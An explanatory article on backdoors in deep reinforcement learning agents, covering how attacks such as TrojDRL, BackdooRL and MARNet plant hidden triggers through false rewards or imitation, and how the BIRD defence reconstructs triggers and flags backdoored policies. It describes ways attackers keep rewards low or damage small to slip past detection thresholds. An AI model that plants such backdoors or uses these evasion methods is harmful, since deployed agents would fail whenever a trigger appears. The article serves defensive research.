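# Detecting and removing backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents

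## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and how does it get there?

A backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants, usually during training. The agent works normally until a particular pattern or event, called the *trigger*, appears, and then it takes actions that make it fail. These attacks began with image classifiers. For example, an attacker could make a network misread any traffic sign that carried a certain mark. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first papers to show that they also work on deep reinforcement learning agents, which choose their actions with a neural network.

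The risk comes from using agents that someone else trained. Training an agent takes a lot of interaction data and tuning, so practitioners increasingly take a finished one from a vendor or a public repository, as Chen, Chin and colleagues note in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026). *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, adds that smaller organisations often can't afford the training and so depend on larger ones. Most of the evidence on backdoors still comes from simulated games, but in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Ye and colleagues used a small printed patch to trigger one on a physical TurtleBot3 robot.

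### An agent that plays Breakout

An agent playing the Atari game Breakout, for example, slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bat a ball up into a wall of bricks. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, here the last few frames of the screen as grids of pixel values. (Strictly, the agent receives an observation, and the state is the actual situation in the game. The difference matters below.) The agent picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, launch the ball, move left or move right. The game then returns the next state and a *reward*, here points for any brick the ball has hit.

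The *policy* is the neural network that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, or more exactly to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to maximise the expected total reward,

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

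A second network, the *value network*, predicts the total reward the agent will collect from a state, $V(s)$, or from a particular action in a state, $Q(s,a)$. It is used only during training, to calculate the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Each update makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Moving towards a falling ball has a high advantage because a miss loses a life, so over millions of frames the agent learns to follow the ball with the paddle.

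### How a false reward plants the backdoor

Suppose an attacker can alter what passes between the game and the agent during training. On a tiny share of frames, the attacker puts a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. When the agent responds to the patch with the action the attacker wants, the *poisoned action*, the attacker reports a high reward that the game never gave. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for finding and removing backdoors, calls this false reward the *poisoned reward* and the game's own points the *actual reward*.

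The training algorithm cannot distinguish poisoned rewards from real ones. The poisoned action earns a large advantage on frames with the patch, so its probability on those frames rises. In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, it ended up at 99 to 100%. The value network learns from the same false rewards and predicts a high total reward whenever the patch is in view. The poisoned rewards stop after training, but the link from patch to action stays in the weights.

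The patch changes only what the agent observes. The ball continues on its real path, but the paddle moves the wrong way and the agent loses a life. Across five backdoored Breakout policies, Chen and colleagues measured an average score of 298 without the patch and 8.0 with it on every frame. An attacker would need far fewer frames, since Kiourti and colleagues found that the agent lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive patched frames, depending on the version of the attack. A normally trained agent lasted 723 frames with the same patch. Twenty frames is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so the backdoor tends to make the agent miss the next return.

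Without the patch, the same agents play well, because the attacker leaves the rewards on ordinary frames alone and nearly all frames are ordinary. For the attacks with a chosen action, 20,000 poisoned frames out of 80 million, or 0.025%, were enough. On the rest, the agent gets normal Breakout training. Without the patch, the backdoored agents' lives lasted 621 to 741 frames on average, compared with 613 for a normally trained agent, and results varied so much from game to game that a viewer wouldn't notice the difference.

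*TrojDRL* sets these aims out formally. Write $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ for the expected total reward of a policy in the *clean environment* $\mathcal{E}$, which never shows the trigger, and $\widetilde{\mathcal{E}}$ for the *poisoned environment*, which is the same game with the trigger in it. Let $\pi^*$ be a normally trained policy and $\widetilde{\pi}$ the backdoored one. Then:

- $|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\widetilde{\pi}, \mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1$: without the trigger, the backdoored policy scores about as well as a normal one.
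- $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\widetilde{\pi}, \widetilde{\mathcal{E}})$ is as large as possible: with the trigger, it does badly.
- $|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \widetilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2$: a normal policy hardly reacts to the trigger.

It would be easy to skip over the last condition, but it does real work. Neural networks are fragile, and plenty of odd-looking inputs will upset a perfectly honest policy. If the patch hurts every Breakout agent equally, then it has exposed a general weakness and nobody has planted anything. A defender who finds a damaging pattern therefore still has to work out which of these it is. (The large drop in reward is not guaranteed either. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, warn that with some newer attacks the reward can look normal while the backdoor is active.)

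The most obvious attacker is whoever trains the agent, such as a contractor, a cloud service, or the uploader of a free model. *TrojDRL* also covers a weaker attacker, who has tampered with the training environment and can change only the states and rewards it produces. In that case, the user trains the agent personally, and may even monitor the process, but still ends up with a backdoor. In later work, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) treats the simulator itself as a way in, and *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) introduces the backdoor through ready-made agents that make only legitimate moves while the victim trains alongside them.

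### The three attacks that most defences face

Researchers have proposed many variants of the attack, but they tend to test defences against the same few. Chen and colleagues evaluated BIRD against three attacks, TrojDRL, BackdooRL and MARNet. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) also report results on "three mainstream" attacks for their later defence, *SHINE*.

TrojDRL, the attack in the Breakout example, uses a *perturbation trigger*, a pattern that the attacker adds to the agent's observation. By default, the pattern is a 3×3 square of pixels in the upper left corner. Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games. They distinguished a targeted version, in which the patch always makes the agent take one chosen action, from an untargeted version, in which it makes the agent act at random. The untargeted version did as much damage in Breakout as the targeted one, which makes sense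 because a paddle that moves at random misses the ball about as reliably as one that always goes left.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argued in *BACKDOORL* that a real-world attacker can seldom edit a victim's sensor readings. Another driver can change the images from a self-driving car's camera by driving in a certain way, but cannot make a landmark vanish. Their attack, BackdooRL, therefore uses an *opponent-action trigger*, a sequence of moves by another agent in the same environment. They tested it in four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where human-shaped or ant-shaped bodies race, block or wrestle each other. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a while. In You Shall Not Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the victim won 49.9% of games against an opponent that behaved normally and 17.0% against one that showed the trigger. Across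 the four games, the victim's win rate dropped by 17 to 37 percentage points.

Those results are less clear-cut than the Atari ones. In the race between humanoids, 69.3% of games with the trigger ended in ties, and the victim lost less often than before (20.8% of games, down from 52.2%). In the sumo game, the backdoored agent won 28.1% of its games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a normal agent, so the backdoor was not perfectly hidden.

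The backdoor also gets in differently. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate agent to lose as fast as possible by rewarding it for the opposite of winning. They then recorded games in which a winning agent played the victim's role until the trigger appeared and the losing agent played it afterwards, and trained the final policy to imitate the recordings. The poisoned reward therefore affected the final policy only through imitation, which need not leave the same traces as training on that reward directly. A defence that looks for those traces may miss the backdoor. The final policy uses an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, because it has to keep failing after the opponent stops showing the trigger. That memory fades within some hundreds of steps, so the losing agent had to lose quickly.

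MARNet, which Yanjiao Chen, Zhicong Zheng and Xueluan Gong published in 2022, brings perturbation triggers to cooperative games, where a team of agents works towards a shared reward. Like TrojDRL, it combines a trigger, a poisoned action and a manipulated reward. In a team, the damage can also spread, because the other agents have learned to rely on the partner that has stopped cooperating. *BLAST* (2025), a later attack that Yu and colleagues summarise, goes further and uses a single backdoored agent to bring down a team of clean ones. MARNet is usually tested on SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where Chen and colleagues attacked teams trained with QMIX, which learns action values, and COMA, which adjusts policies directly.

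### Why defences for image classifiers do not carry over

By 2019 many defences against backdoors in image classifiers already existed. Kiourti and colleagues tried such defences on reinforcement learning agents, with poor results, and the reasons help explain how the problem differs for these agents.

Some classifier defences search the training data for suspicious examples, but a defender who downloads a finished policy doesn't have that data. Even a defender who has the data has no correct labels to check it against. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacker of a classifier corrupts pairs of sample and label, while the attacker of an agent corrupts records of state, action and reward. Activation clustering, one of these defences, checks whether the network's internal activity for each output falls into two groups, one for clean inputs and one for poisoned ones.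 It failed on the Breakout agent because there were too few poisoned frames to form their own group, and because the agent seemed to choose the same action for more than one reason even on clean frames. An agent may move left because the ball is on the left or because it is about to bounce there, whereas a classifier has more or less one reason to answer "stop sign".

Neural Cleanse, another classifier defence, needs no training data. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest patch that pushes every input to that output, and it flags a backdoor if one output needs an unusually small patch. It worked fairly well on the targeted Breakout attack, where it produced something close to the true patch. On the untargeted attack, it returned a different pattern for each of the four actions, none of them the real trigger. The method assumes that a backdoor has a single target class, but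 this trigger led to a range of actions. The MuJoCo games have no classes to test, since an action there is a set of continuous joint movements. An attacker may also target more than a single action. Ma and colleagues distinguish backdoors that force one action, such as a sharp turn at a bad moment, from backdoors that switch the agent to a new policy, such as driving to the hospital instead of the school by whatever route.

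Unlike a classifier's wrong answer, an agent's wrong action changes the next state, which shapes the next decision, so small deviations can build up into a disaster. One wrong paddle movement in Breakout often does no harm, but twenty in a row lose a life. This makes backdoors more harmful, but it also means their effects take longer to appear. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) plotted the accumulated reward of agents whose backdoor was active and found little difference from normal agents at the first step. The two could be safely told apart only after about 40 steps.

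A trigger can also be *sequential*, meaning that it is complete only after several time steps, such as standing still in BackdooRL. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe triggers that run over tens or hundreds of steps, and treat the pixel patch as the special case of length one. Longer triggers are very hard to search for. An opponent with four possible moves can produce over a million different sequences of ten steps, and the defender does not know the trigger's length. If the moves are continuous joint movements, there is no finite list of sequences to search.

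### What the defender has to work with

In the standard scenario, a user has downloaded or commissioned a policy and wants to check it before relying on it. The user did not see the training and does not know whether the policy has a backdoor. If it does, the user does not know the trigger, the poisoned action, or how the attacker manipulated the reward.

Defences differ in what they assume the user has, so their results are hard to compare without keeping track of those assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume a fairly well-equipped defender, with the policy's weights, the matching value network, a clean environment, and enough computing power to retrain the policy somewhat but not to train a new one from scratch. Guo and colleagues do without the value network. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, and Chen, Chin and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so the defender can watch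 what it does but cannot look inside it. Chen, Chin and colleagues also give the defender a simulator for trying out possible triggers, arguing that people in safety-critical fields test their agents in simulators anyway. Yu and colleagues rule out retraining.

The assumption that the seller supplies the value network is probably the weakest of these. An agent needs only its policy to act, so a seller has no particular reason to include the value network, and a dishonest seller could supply a harmless one from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues discuss how BIRD might handle both cases.

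A defender who can change the weights usually does so by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained policy further. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on Atari games and simulated robots. PPO divides the new probability of each action by the old one and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this avoids large updates that could wreck what the policy has already learned.

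Fine-tuning can still damage good behaviour over many updates, so it helps to measure how far the policy has drifted. The common measure is the *KL divergence* between two distributions over actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they part. If the old policy moved left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and the new one splits them evenly, then the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.51.

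The simplest thing a defender could try is to fine-tune the suspicious policy on normal games and hope that the backdoor fades. Wang and colleagues tested this on their own attack, with 1,000 normal games and 200 passes of training. The victim's win rate under the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three of the four environments, and fell by 4.9 in the humanoid race. Another 500 passes changed almost nothing. They guess that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so the extra training strengthens the winning behaviour and leaves the losing behaviour unchanged. To train away the losing behaviour, a defender would have to show the agent something close to the trigger, which the attacker has kept secret.

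## How does BIRD reconstruct a trigger it has never seen?

BIRD searches for the trigger using the agent's value network. The attacker's false rewards have distorted that network too, so Chen and colleagues look for a change to the agent's observations that raises the network's predictions as much as possible. They call this change the *restored trigger*, and it may differ from the true one. The search doesn't require an example of the real trigger or knowledge of the attacker's reward function.

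Suppose, for illustration, that a good Breakout agent scores one point every 20 frames and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The value network's predictions then average about $0.05 / (1 - 0.99) = 5$. If the attacker added one false point to the reward on each patched frame, the prediction for a patched frame should be about $1 + 0.99 \times 5$, or roughly 6. Most other small patches would leave the average near 5, so a patch that raises it to about 6 would stand out.

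### The objective

With the action $a$ written out explicitly, Chen and colleagues' objective is

$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_s \rho^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q_{\pi}(s+\Delta, a).$$

The candidate trigger $\Delta$ is an array of the same size as the observation that gives the change to each pixel. The weight $\rho^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy reaches state $s$ in the clean environment, with later visits counting somewhat less, so the frames the agent sees often matter most. $\pi(a \mid s+\Delta)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ when it sees the changed frame, and $Q_{\pi}(s+\Delta, a)$ is the value network's prediction for that action in that frame. The policy stays fixed. In practice, the defender runs it in the clean game and averages over the frames it encounters.

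The inner sum is the value of the changed frame, $V(s+\Delta)$, because a state's value is the average value of the actions the policy would take there. BIRD can therefore work with either kind of value network.

Both networks need the changed frame as input. If the value network received the original frame instead, it would predict fairly accurately that the poisoned action, moving away from the ball, loses points. The false reward came only with the patch, so it affects the predictions only when the patch is present.

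A clean agent's value network never learned from false rewards, so Chen and colleagues expect the search to find either a change that steers the agent towards better actions or one that makes little difference. They add that a helpful change is hard to find when the task is difficult. A separate step in BIRD distinguishes clean agents from backdoored ones by measuring how much the restored trigger lowers the agent's actual reward.

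However, the value network's prediction does not have to rise on patched frames, even in the attack that BIRD's derivation follows most closely. In the targeted version of TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues want the poisoned action to look better than the other actions on a patched frame. They try not to give the frame itself a high value, because then every action would look good. A network that predicts $Q$ should still give the poisoned action a high value, but TrojDRL trains with a network that predicts only $V$, and that prediction may rise much less.

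The untargeted version of the attack rewards whatever the agent does on a patched frame, so the frame's value should clearly rise. This probably gives BIRD its clearest signal. Chen and colleagues, whose main results are for this version, describe it as the harder one to detect, which is true for methods that look for a single target action.

### Ruling out noise

Maximising this objective directly would probably produce noise, whether or not the policy has a backdoor, because neural networks respond to many faint, scattered changes and a search over thousands of pixels will find some of them. Chen and colleagues therefore add two penalties based on what attackers usually do.

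The first is on size, $R_1(\Delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta_{ij}|$, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden tends to use a small trigger. The second is on differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_2(\Delta) = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i+1,j} - \Delta_{i,j})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i,j+1} - \Delta_{i,j})^2.$$

This favours solid patches, which are easier to place in the physical world than scattered dots. For example, suppose nine pixels each change by 1. If they form a solid 3×3 square in the corner of the screen, $R_1 = 9$ and $R_2 = 6$, because only the six borders between changed and unchanged pixels contribute to $R_2$. If they are nine separate dots away from the edges, $R_1$ is still 9, so the size penalty alone doesn't favour either pattern, but $R_2$ rises to 36.

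Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the change to a pixel, $\Delta_{ij}$, must lie between −1 and 1. For each pixel, BIRD draws a number $p_{ij}$ from a *Beta distribution*, one of a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, and sets $\Delta_{ij} = 2p_{ij} - 1$. The search adjusts these distributions. Chen and colleagues argue, from earlier work on explaining image classifiers, that this gives more stable and less noisy results than solving for the pixel changes directly.

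A Beta distribution has two parameters, which would double the number of unknowns. BIRD fixes the first at a constant $\alpha$ and writes the second as $\alpha + e$, leaving one unknown, $e$, per pixel. The mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(2\alpha + e)$, so the mean change to the pixel is

$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + e} - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula works out as follows:

- $e = 0$ gives $2/2 - 1 = 0$, so on average the pixel does not change.
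- $e = 2$ gives $2/4 - 1 = -0.5$, which darkens it.
- $e = -0.5$ gives $2/1.5 - 1 \approx +0.33$, which brightens it.

Both parameters of a Beta distribution must be positive, so $e$ must be greater than −1 here. All the brightening changes therefore use values of $e$ between −1 and 0, while the darkening changes use the whole range of positive values. For example, a change of +0.9 needs $e \approx -0.95$, and one of −0.9 needs $e = 18$.

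At $e = 0$, the draws average zero but still range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which lets the search try many patterns. A larger $\alpha$ narrows this spread, although Chen and colleagues report that the results depend little on $\alpha$. The restored trigger uses the mean of each distribution, which removes the random variation of the draws.

So far we have assumed that the trigger is the same in every frame. An attacker might move it or change its shape, so BIRD computes $e$ with a small neural network, $f_\theta(s)$, which takes the current frame as input. If the trigger is fixed, the network can learn to give the same output for every frame. Chen and colleagues tried to build an attack with a moving trigger to test this design, but could not make the attack work well.

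The network also helps with ordinary patches. TrojDRL's patch overwrites the pixels beneath it, whereas BIRD adds a change $\Delta$ to them. Turning a black pixel white means adding 1, but turning a grey pixel of 0.4 white means adding 0.6, so a fixed patch needs a different $\Delta$ when the background beneath it changes from frame to frame.

Because the search can choose a new pattern for every frame, it may produce *adversarial examples* instead of recovering the backdoor trigger. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that such an alteration is tailored to one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger works on almost any image. The penalties help somewhat, but the search alone can't show that a successful pattern is a planted trigger.

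### Why the search uses trial and error

Put together, the full objective in the paper is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_s \sim B_s}\left[\eta_s(\pi(p_s)) + \lambda_1 R_1(p_s) + \lambda_2 R_2(p_s)\right].$$

Here $B_s$ is the set of Beta distributions for frame $s$, $p_s$ is one draw from them, and $\eta_s$ is the inner sum of the first objective with $\Delta = 2p_s - 1$. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the penalties.

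The equation adds the penalty terms inside a maximisation, so their weights must be negative. Positive weights would reward large, scattered triggers. The equation also applies the size penalty to $p_s$, although the paper first defines it for $\Delta$. Implemented as written, the size penalty would push every $p_{ij}$ towards 0, which means a change of −1, the largest possible darkening. The penalty presumably applies to $2p_s - 1$.

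The search maximises this objective with *REINFORCE*, a standard policy-gradient method. It treats $f_\theta$ as if it were a second policy, whose action is to choose a perturbation. One round goes like this:

1. Take a frame from normal play and compute $f_\theta(s)$, which fixes the Beta distribution for each pixel.
2. Draw a perturbation from those distributions and add it to the frame.
3. Give the changed frame to the agent's policy and value network, and record the predicted total reward, less the penalties, as the score.
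4. Adjust $\theta$ so that high-scoring perturbations become more likely.

In symbols, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}(s, p_s)\, \nabla_\theta \log B_s(p_s)\right].$$

If one draw darkens the corner and scores 5.0 while another brightens it and scores 5.9, the distributions shift towards brightening. The gradient passes only through the probability of the draw. This stage uses only the outputs of the value network and the policy, so it could run without access to either network's weights.

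Chen and colleagues avoid following the gradient back through the value network to find the pixel changes that raise its output fastest, although that would be more direct. That method is the usual way to make adversarial examples, and it could easily produce a pattern that inflates the predicted return without changing what the agent does. In Breakout, for instance, altering a few pixels might make the value network predict a higher return while the paddle moves as before. BIRD also leaves the value network's weights unchanged during the search.

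This precaution makes the value network harder to fool, but not impossible. Changing the search method does not change the objective, so a pattern that only inflates the prediction still gets as high a score as a real trigger with the same prediction. Trial and error is bad at finding the fine, coordinated pixel changes that gradients find easily, and the two penalties already discourage many of those changes. The stronger safeguard is to run the agent in the game with the restored trigger added and check whether it does worse.

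BIRD's trial-and-error search can be fast. Yu and colleagues timed it on four Atari games and found that restoring a trigger took 12 minutes, compared with 4.8 hours for SHINE, which finds triggers by examining recorded games. They say BIRD is faster because its search can converge early.

### How Neural Cleanse differs

BIRD belongs to a family of methods that reconstruct triggers by optimisation, and Neural Cleanse is the best-known member. It writes a trigger as a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, where the mask determines how far the pattern overwrites each pixel. For each class $y_t$, it solves

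$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda |m|,$$

where $A$ applies the trigger to a clean image $x$, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ measures how far the output is from $y_t$. The second term keeps the mask small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the trigger sends more than 99% of clean images to the chosen class.

The test for an unusually small trigger scores each class by taking the distance between its trigger's size and the median size, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor if the trigger is smaller than the median. All six backdoored classifiers tested scored above 3, and the matching clean ones scored below 2.

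The first problem with using this method on agents is that the test for an unusually small trigger has few sizes to compare. A Breakout agent has four actions, so the test has only four sizes, whereas the classifiers in the original tests had between 10 and 2,622 classes. Suppose the smallest triggers for a clean agent have sizes 30, 60, 70 and 80. The median is 65, the median distance from it is 10, and the smallest trigger scores $35/(1.4826 \times 10)$, or about 2.4. The method would flag this clean agent, although one action is only somewhat easier to force than the others.

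Clean agents may well have actions that are easy to force. A Breakout agent's choice depends mostly on the ball's position, and the ball covers only a few pixels, so a small smudge that looks like a ball on the left could make a clean agent move left. In a traffic-sign classifier, the sign takes up much of the image, so turning any sign into any other should take a much larger change.

Neural Cleanse failed on TrojDRL's untargeted attack because it assumes a single target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) makes the same assumption when it measures an attack's success as the share of triggered images from other classes that are classified as the target class. BIRD does not need to identify the poisoned action, because the value network scores whatever the policy does, including continuous joint movements.

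Yu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse and BIRD as complete defences, covering both finding the trigger and repairing the agent. Under the true trigger, backdoored Breakout agents averaged 33.1 points with no defence, 23.2 after Neural Cleanse and 404.0 after BIRD. In the cooperative StarCraft battles with QMIX, the teams won 25.9% of games under the trigger after Neural Cleanse and 95.1% after BIRD. Yu and colleagues attribute the Neural Cleanse results to poor trigger reconstruction. Neural Cleanse did better in Space Invaders, where it raised the score under the trigger from 114.1 to 396.7, though BIRD raised it to 653.2.

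Guo and Huang also tested Neural Cleanse on what they call hard-coded attacks. Its AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates backdoored from clean behaviour, was near 0.5, about the same as guessing. If hard-coding means that a fixed rule outside the trained networks switches the agent to a failing policy, BIRD should also perform poorly, because the value network would not have been trained on false rewards.

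Even on image classifiers, a reconstructed trigger can look quite different from the real one. In one face recognition model, the true trigger covered 576 pixels and Neural Cleanse returned a mask of size 171. In another, the figures were 3,481 and 311, and the reconstruction was in a different part of the image. Both reconstructions still worked as triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor does not need. BIRD also has a size penalty, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its restored triggers do not always match the true ones.

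### What the search depends on

BIRD assumes that the policy contains a single backdoor. If there were two, the search would presumably settle on the trigger that raised the predictions more, and removing that backdoor could leave the other in place. The penalties also favour a small, dense patch, so a watermark spread across the screen would do badly on both. Chen and colleagues list watermark triggers as future work.

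Opponent-action triggers fit the method less naturally than patches. Here $\Delta$ represents how the opponent's trigger move changes what the victim observes. Chen and colleagues say that BIRD applies directly to this case, but there is less reason to expect a smooth pattern, because observations in the MuJoCo games are numbers describing bodies rather than images, and neighbouring numbers may be unrelated. The search also scores each frame separately, while the trigger in BackdooRL is an opponent standing still for some time. *BLAST* points out that BIRD also assumes the poisoned action comes at the same moment as the trigger.

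The assumption about rewards matters more. Chen and colleagues describe the poisoned reward as "ultra-high", but an attacker can choose a smaller one, and Kiourti and colleagues keep theirs within the game's normal range to avoid notice. Yu and colleagues tested BIRD against an attack that keeps its false rewards within set limits. BIRD's *mitigation rate*, the share of lost performance that a defence recovers under the trigger, fell from 0.883 on ordinary attacks to 0.641. They attribute the drop to BIRD identifying the trigger less accurately. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* shows that an attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the rewards, in which case the premise of BIRD's search no longer holds.

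The defender also needs the matching value network, a requirement that Guo and Huang consider a weakness of BIRD. A seller may omit the network or supply a harmless one instead, and Chen and colleagues address both cases in a supplement.

Training a replacement value network would probably not help a defender find the trigger. The defender could run the suspicious policy in the clean environment and train a new network to predict its rewards. But that network would learn only from actual rewards on frames without the trigger, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a high reward when the trigger appears. The same problem arises if the attacker supplies a harmless value network, and the defender may then not know that anything is missing. In either case, the search would still return some pattern, but probably not the trigger, and the defender could mistake a backdoored policy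 for a clean one.

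## How does BIRD decide whether a policy has a backdoor?

BIRD's search returns a pattern for every policy, clean or backdoored, so a second step has to check whether the pattern is a trigger. Chen and colleagues run the agent in the game with and without the pattern and compare the points it actually earns. If the agent plays far worse with the pattern, they treat the pattern as a trigger and the policy as backdoored.

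The test has four steps:

1. Let the policy play $K$ rounds of the clean game and record its average actual reward, $\bar\eta(\pi)$.
2. Let it play another $K$ rounds with the restored trigger added to its observation at every time step, and record the new average, $\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta)$.
3. Divide the change by $\eta_{\max}$, the environment's maximum reward difference:

$$\phi(\pi, \Delta) = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}.$$

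4. Flag the policy if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

The score $\phi$ ranges from −1 to 1. This step does not use the value network, so a pattern that only inflates that network's predictions scores about 0.

Chen and colleagues show the restored trigger on every frame to give any backdoor the most opportunity to do damage. They call this an extreme case of the attack. For opponent-action triggers, their formula also applies $\Delta$ to the state of the game, since an opponent's move changes the game itself as well as what the victim sees.

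### Why a clean policy should score near zero

For a clean agent, the search should find a pattern that either helps the agent, giving a positive $\phi$, or makes little difference. A well-trained agent has little room to improve, so $\phi$ should be close to 0 for most clean policies.

This relies on the value network's predictions staying accurate when the frame changes, which isn't guaranteed. A clean value network has never seen a frame with the restored pattern. In Breakout, for example, a pattern might look enough like a second ball to raise the predicted score while drawing the paddle away from the real ball. The clean policy would then do worse, and $\phi$ would be negative. The threshold has to allow for such cases.

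### What the threshold lets through

Chen and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean policies from which to work out a normal range for $\phi$. They therefore fix one threshold in advance and set it at a strict −0.9 to avoid false alarms.

Suppose a game's maximum reward difference is 300. If the restored trigger cuts a policy's average reward from 300 to 15, then $\phi = (15 - 300)/300 = -0.95$, and BIRD flags the policy. If the trigger cuts the average from 300 to 60, then $\phi = -0.8$, and the policy passes even though it lost 80% of its reward.

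An attacker can therefore escape the test by doing less damage. A backdoor that halves an agent's score would be serious in most applications but would not come close to −0.9. Yu and colleagues warn that the reward may also fail to reflect the harm. For example, a car that drives smoothly to the hospital instead of the school may earn nearly all of its usual reward if the reward is mostly for safe driving. Some later detectors therefore do not use reward.

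### How well the test did

Chen and colleagues tried the test in nine attack scenarios. Four used TrojDRL's untargeted attack on Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders, Qbert and Seaquest), two used MARNet on StarCraft teams, and three used BackdooRL on two-player MuJoCo games. In each scenario, they trained five backdoored policies and five clean ones, then ran the test on each policy separately.

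Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a newer method, both reconstruct triggers for image classifiers. They can be applied to agents by treating each possible action as a class, but they can't handle the continuous movements of the MuJoCo games, so they could be compared with BIRD in only six of the nine scenarios. Both did poorly in all six, and BIRD did much better.

This was partly to be expected, since both methods look for a single target action and the untargeted attack in the four Atari games has none. In the two-player games, Chen and colleagues did not compare BIRD with any other method. Guo and colleagues had already built PolicyCleanse to detect backdoors in these games, but Chen and colleagues did not test it, noting that it was still a preprint without public code.

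The results are F1 scores. If $TP$ is the number of backdoored policies that the test flags, $FP$ the number of clean policies it flags, and $FN$ the number of backdoored policies it misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

BIRD scored 1.000 on Space Invaders and on the StarCraft teams trained with COMA, 0.909 on Qbert, and 0.667 on You Shall Not Pass.

An F1 of 0.909 is 10/11, so with only ten policies, BIRD must have caught all five backdoored ones and flagged one clean one. That clean Qbert policy therefore scored −0.9 or lower, which means its restored "trigger" severely hurt its performance even though the policy had no backdoor. The strict threshold was meant to prevent such false positives, and this one shows that clean policies don't always score near zero.

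An F1 of 0.667 is no better than the score of a detector that flags every policy, since five hits and five false alarms give 10/15. Four hits with three false alarms, or three hits with one, would also give 0.667. All three outcomes include a false alarm, so BIRD must also have flagged at least one clean policy in You Shall Not Pass.

False alarms matter more in practice than in an experiment where half the policies are backdoored. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded policies have a backdoor, and the test catches all 10 but also flags one in five clean policies, as it did on Qbert. It would then flag 198 clean policies, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

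One in five is a very rough estimate of the false alarm rate, and the perfect scores are rough estimates too. A test that catches five backdoors out of five could, at 95% confidence, still miss up to 45% of them in the long run. Guo and colleagues evaluated PolicyCleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and environment. Catching 50 out of 50 would lower that limit to about 6%.

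### Reward compared with trigger size

To find out how much the reward test contributes, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a size test in three scenarios, using the same policies and restored triggers. The size test counts how many pixels or other entries the restored trigger changes, instead of measuring the loss of reward, and flags policies with small triggers. With the size threshold carefully tuned for the best result, the F1 score fell from 0.909 to 0.571 on Qbert, from 1.000 to 0.347 on COMA, and from 0.667 to 0.263 on You Shall Not Pass.

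Trigger size is likely to be a poor sign of a backdoor, because adversarial examples and noise can also be small, and an attacker can choose a larger trigger. Size is also hard to measure in BIRD's search, which gives each pixel an average change that is seldom exactly zero. The measured size therefore depends on the threshold chosen for counting a pixel as changed.

Still, a test based on trigger size can score higher than any of the three figures given for it. A threshold large enough to include every trigger would flag all ten policies and score 0.667. Two of the figures, 0.347 and 0.263, are presumably averages of some kind, because no combination of hits and false alarms among five backdoored and five clean policies gives either one. It is fairer to compare the reward test with 0.667, which it clearly beats on Qbert and COMA but only matches on You Shall Not Pass.

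### What to divide by

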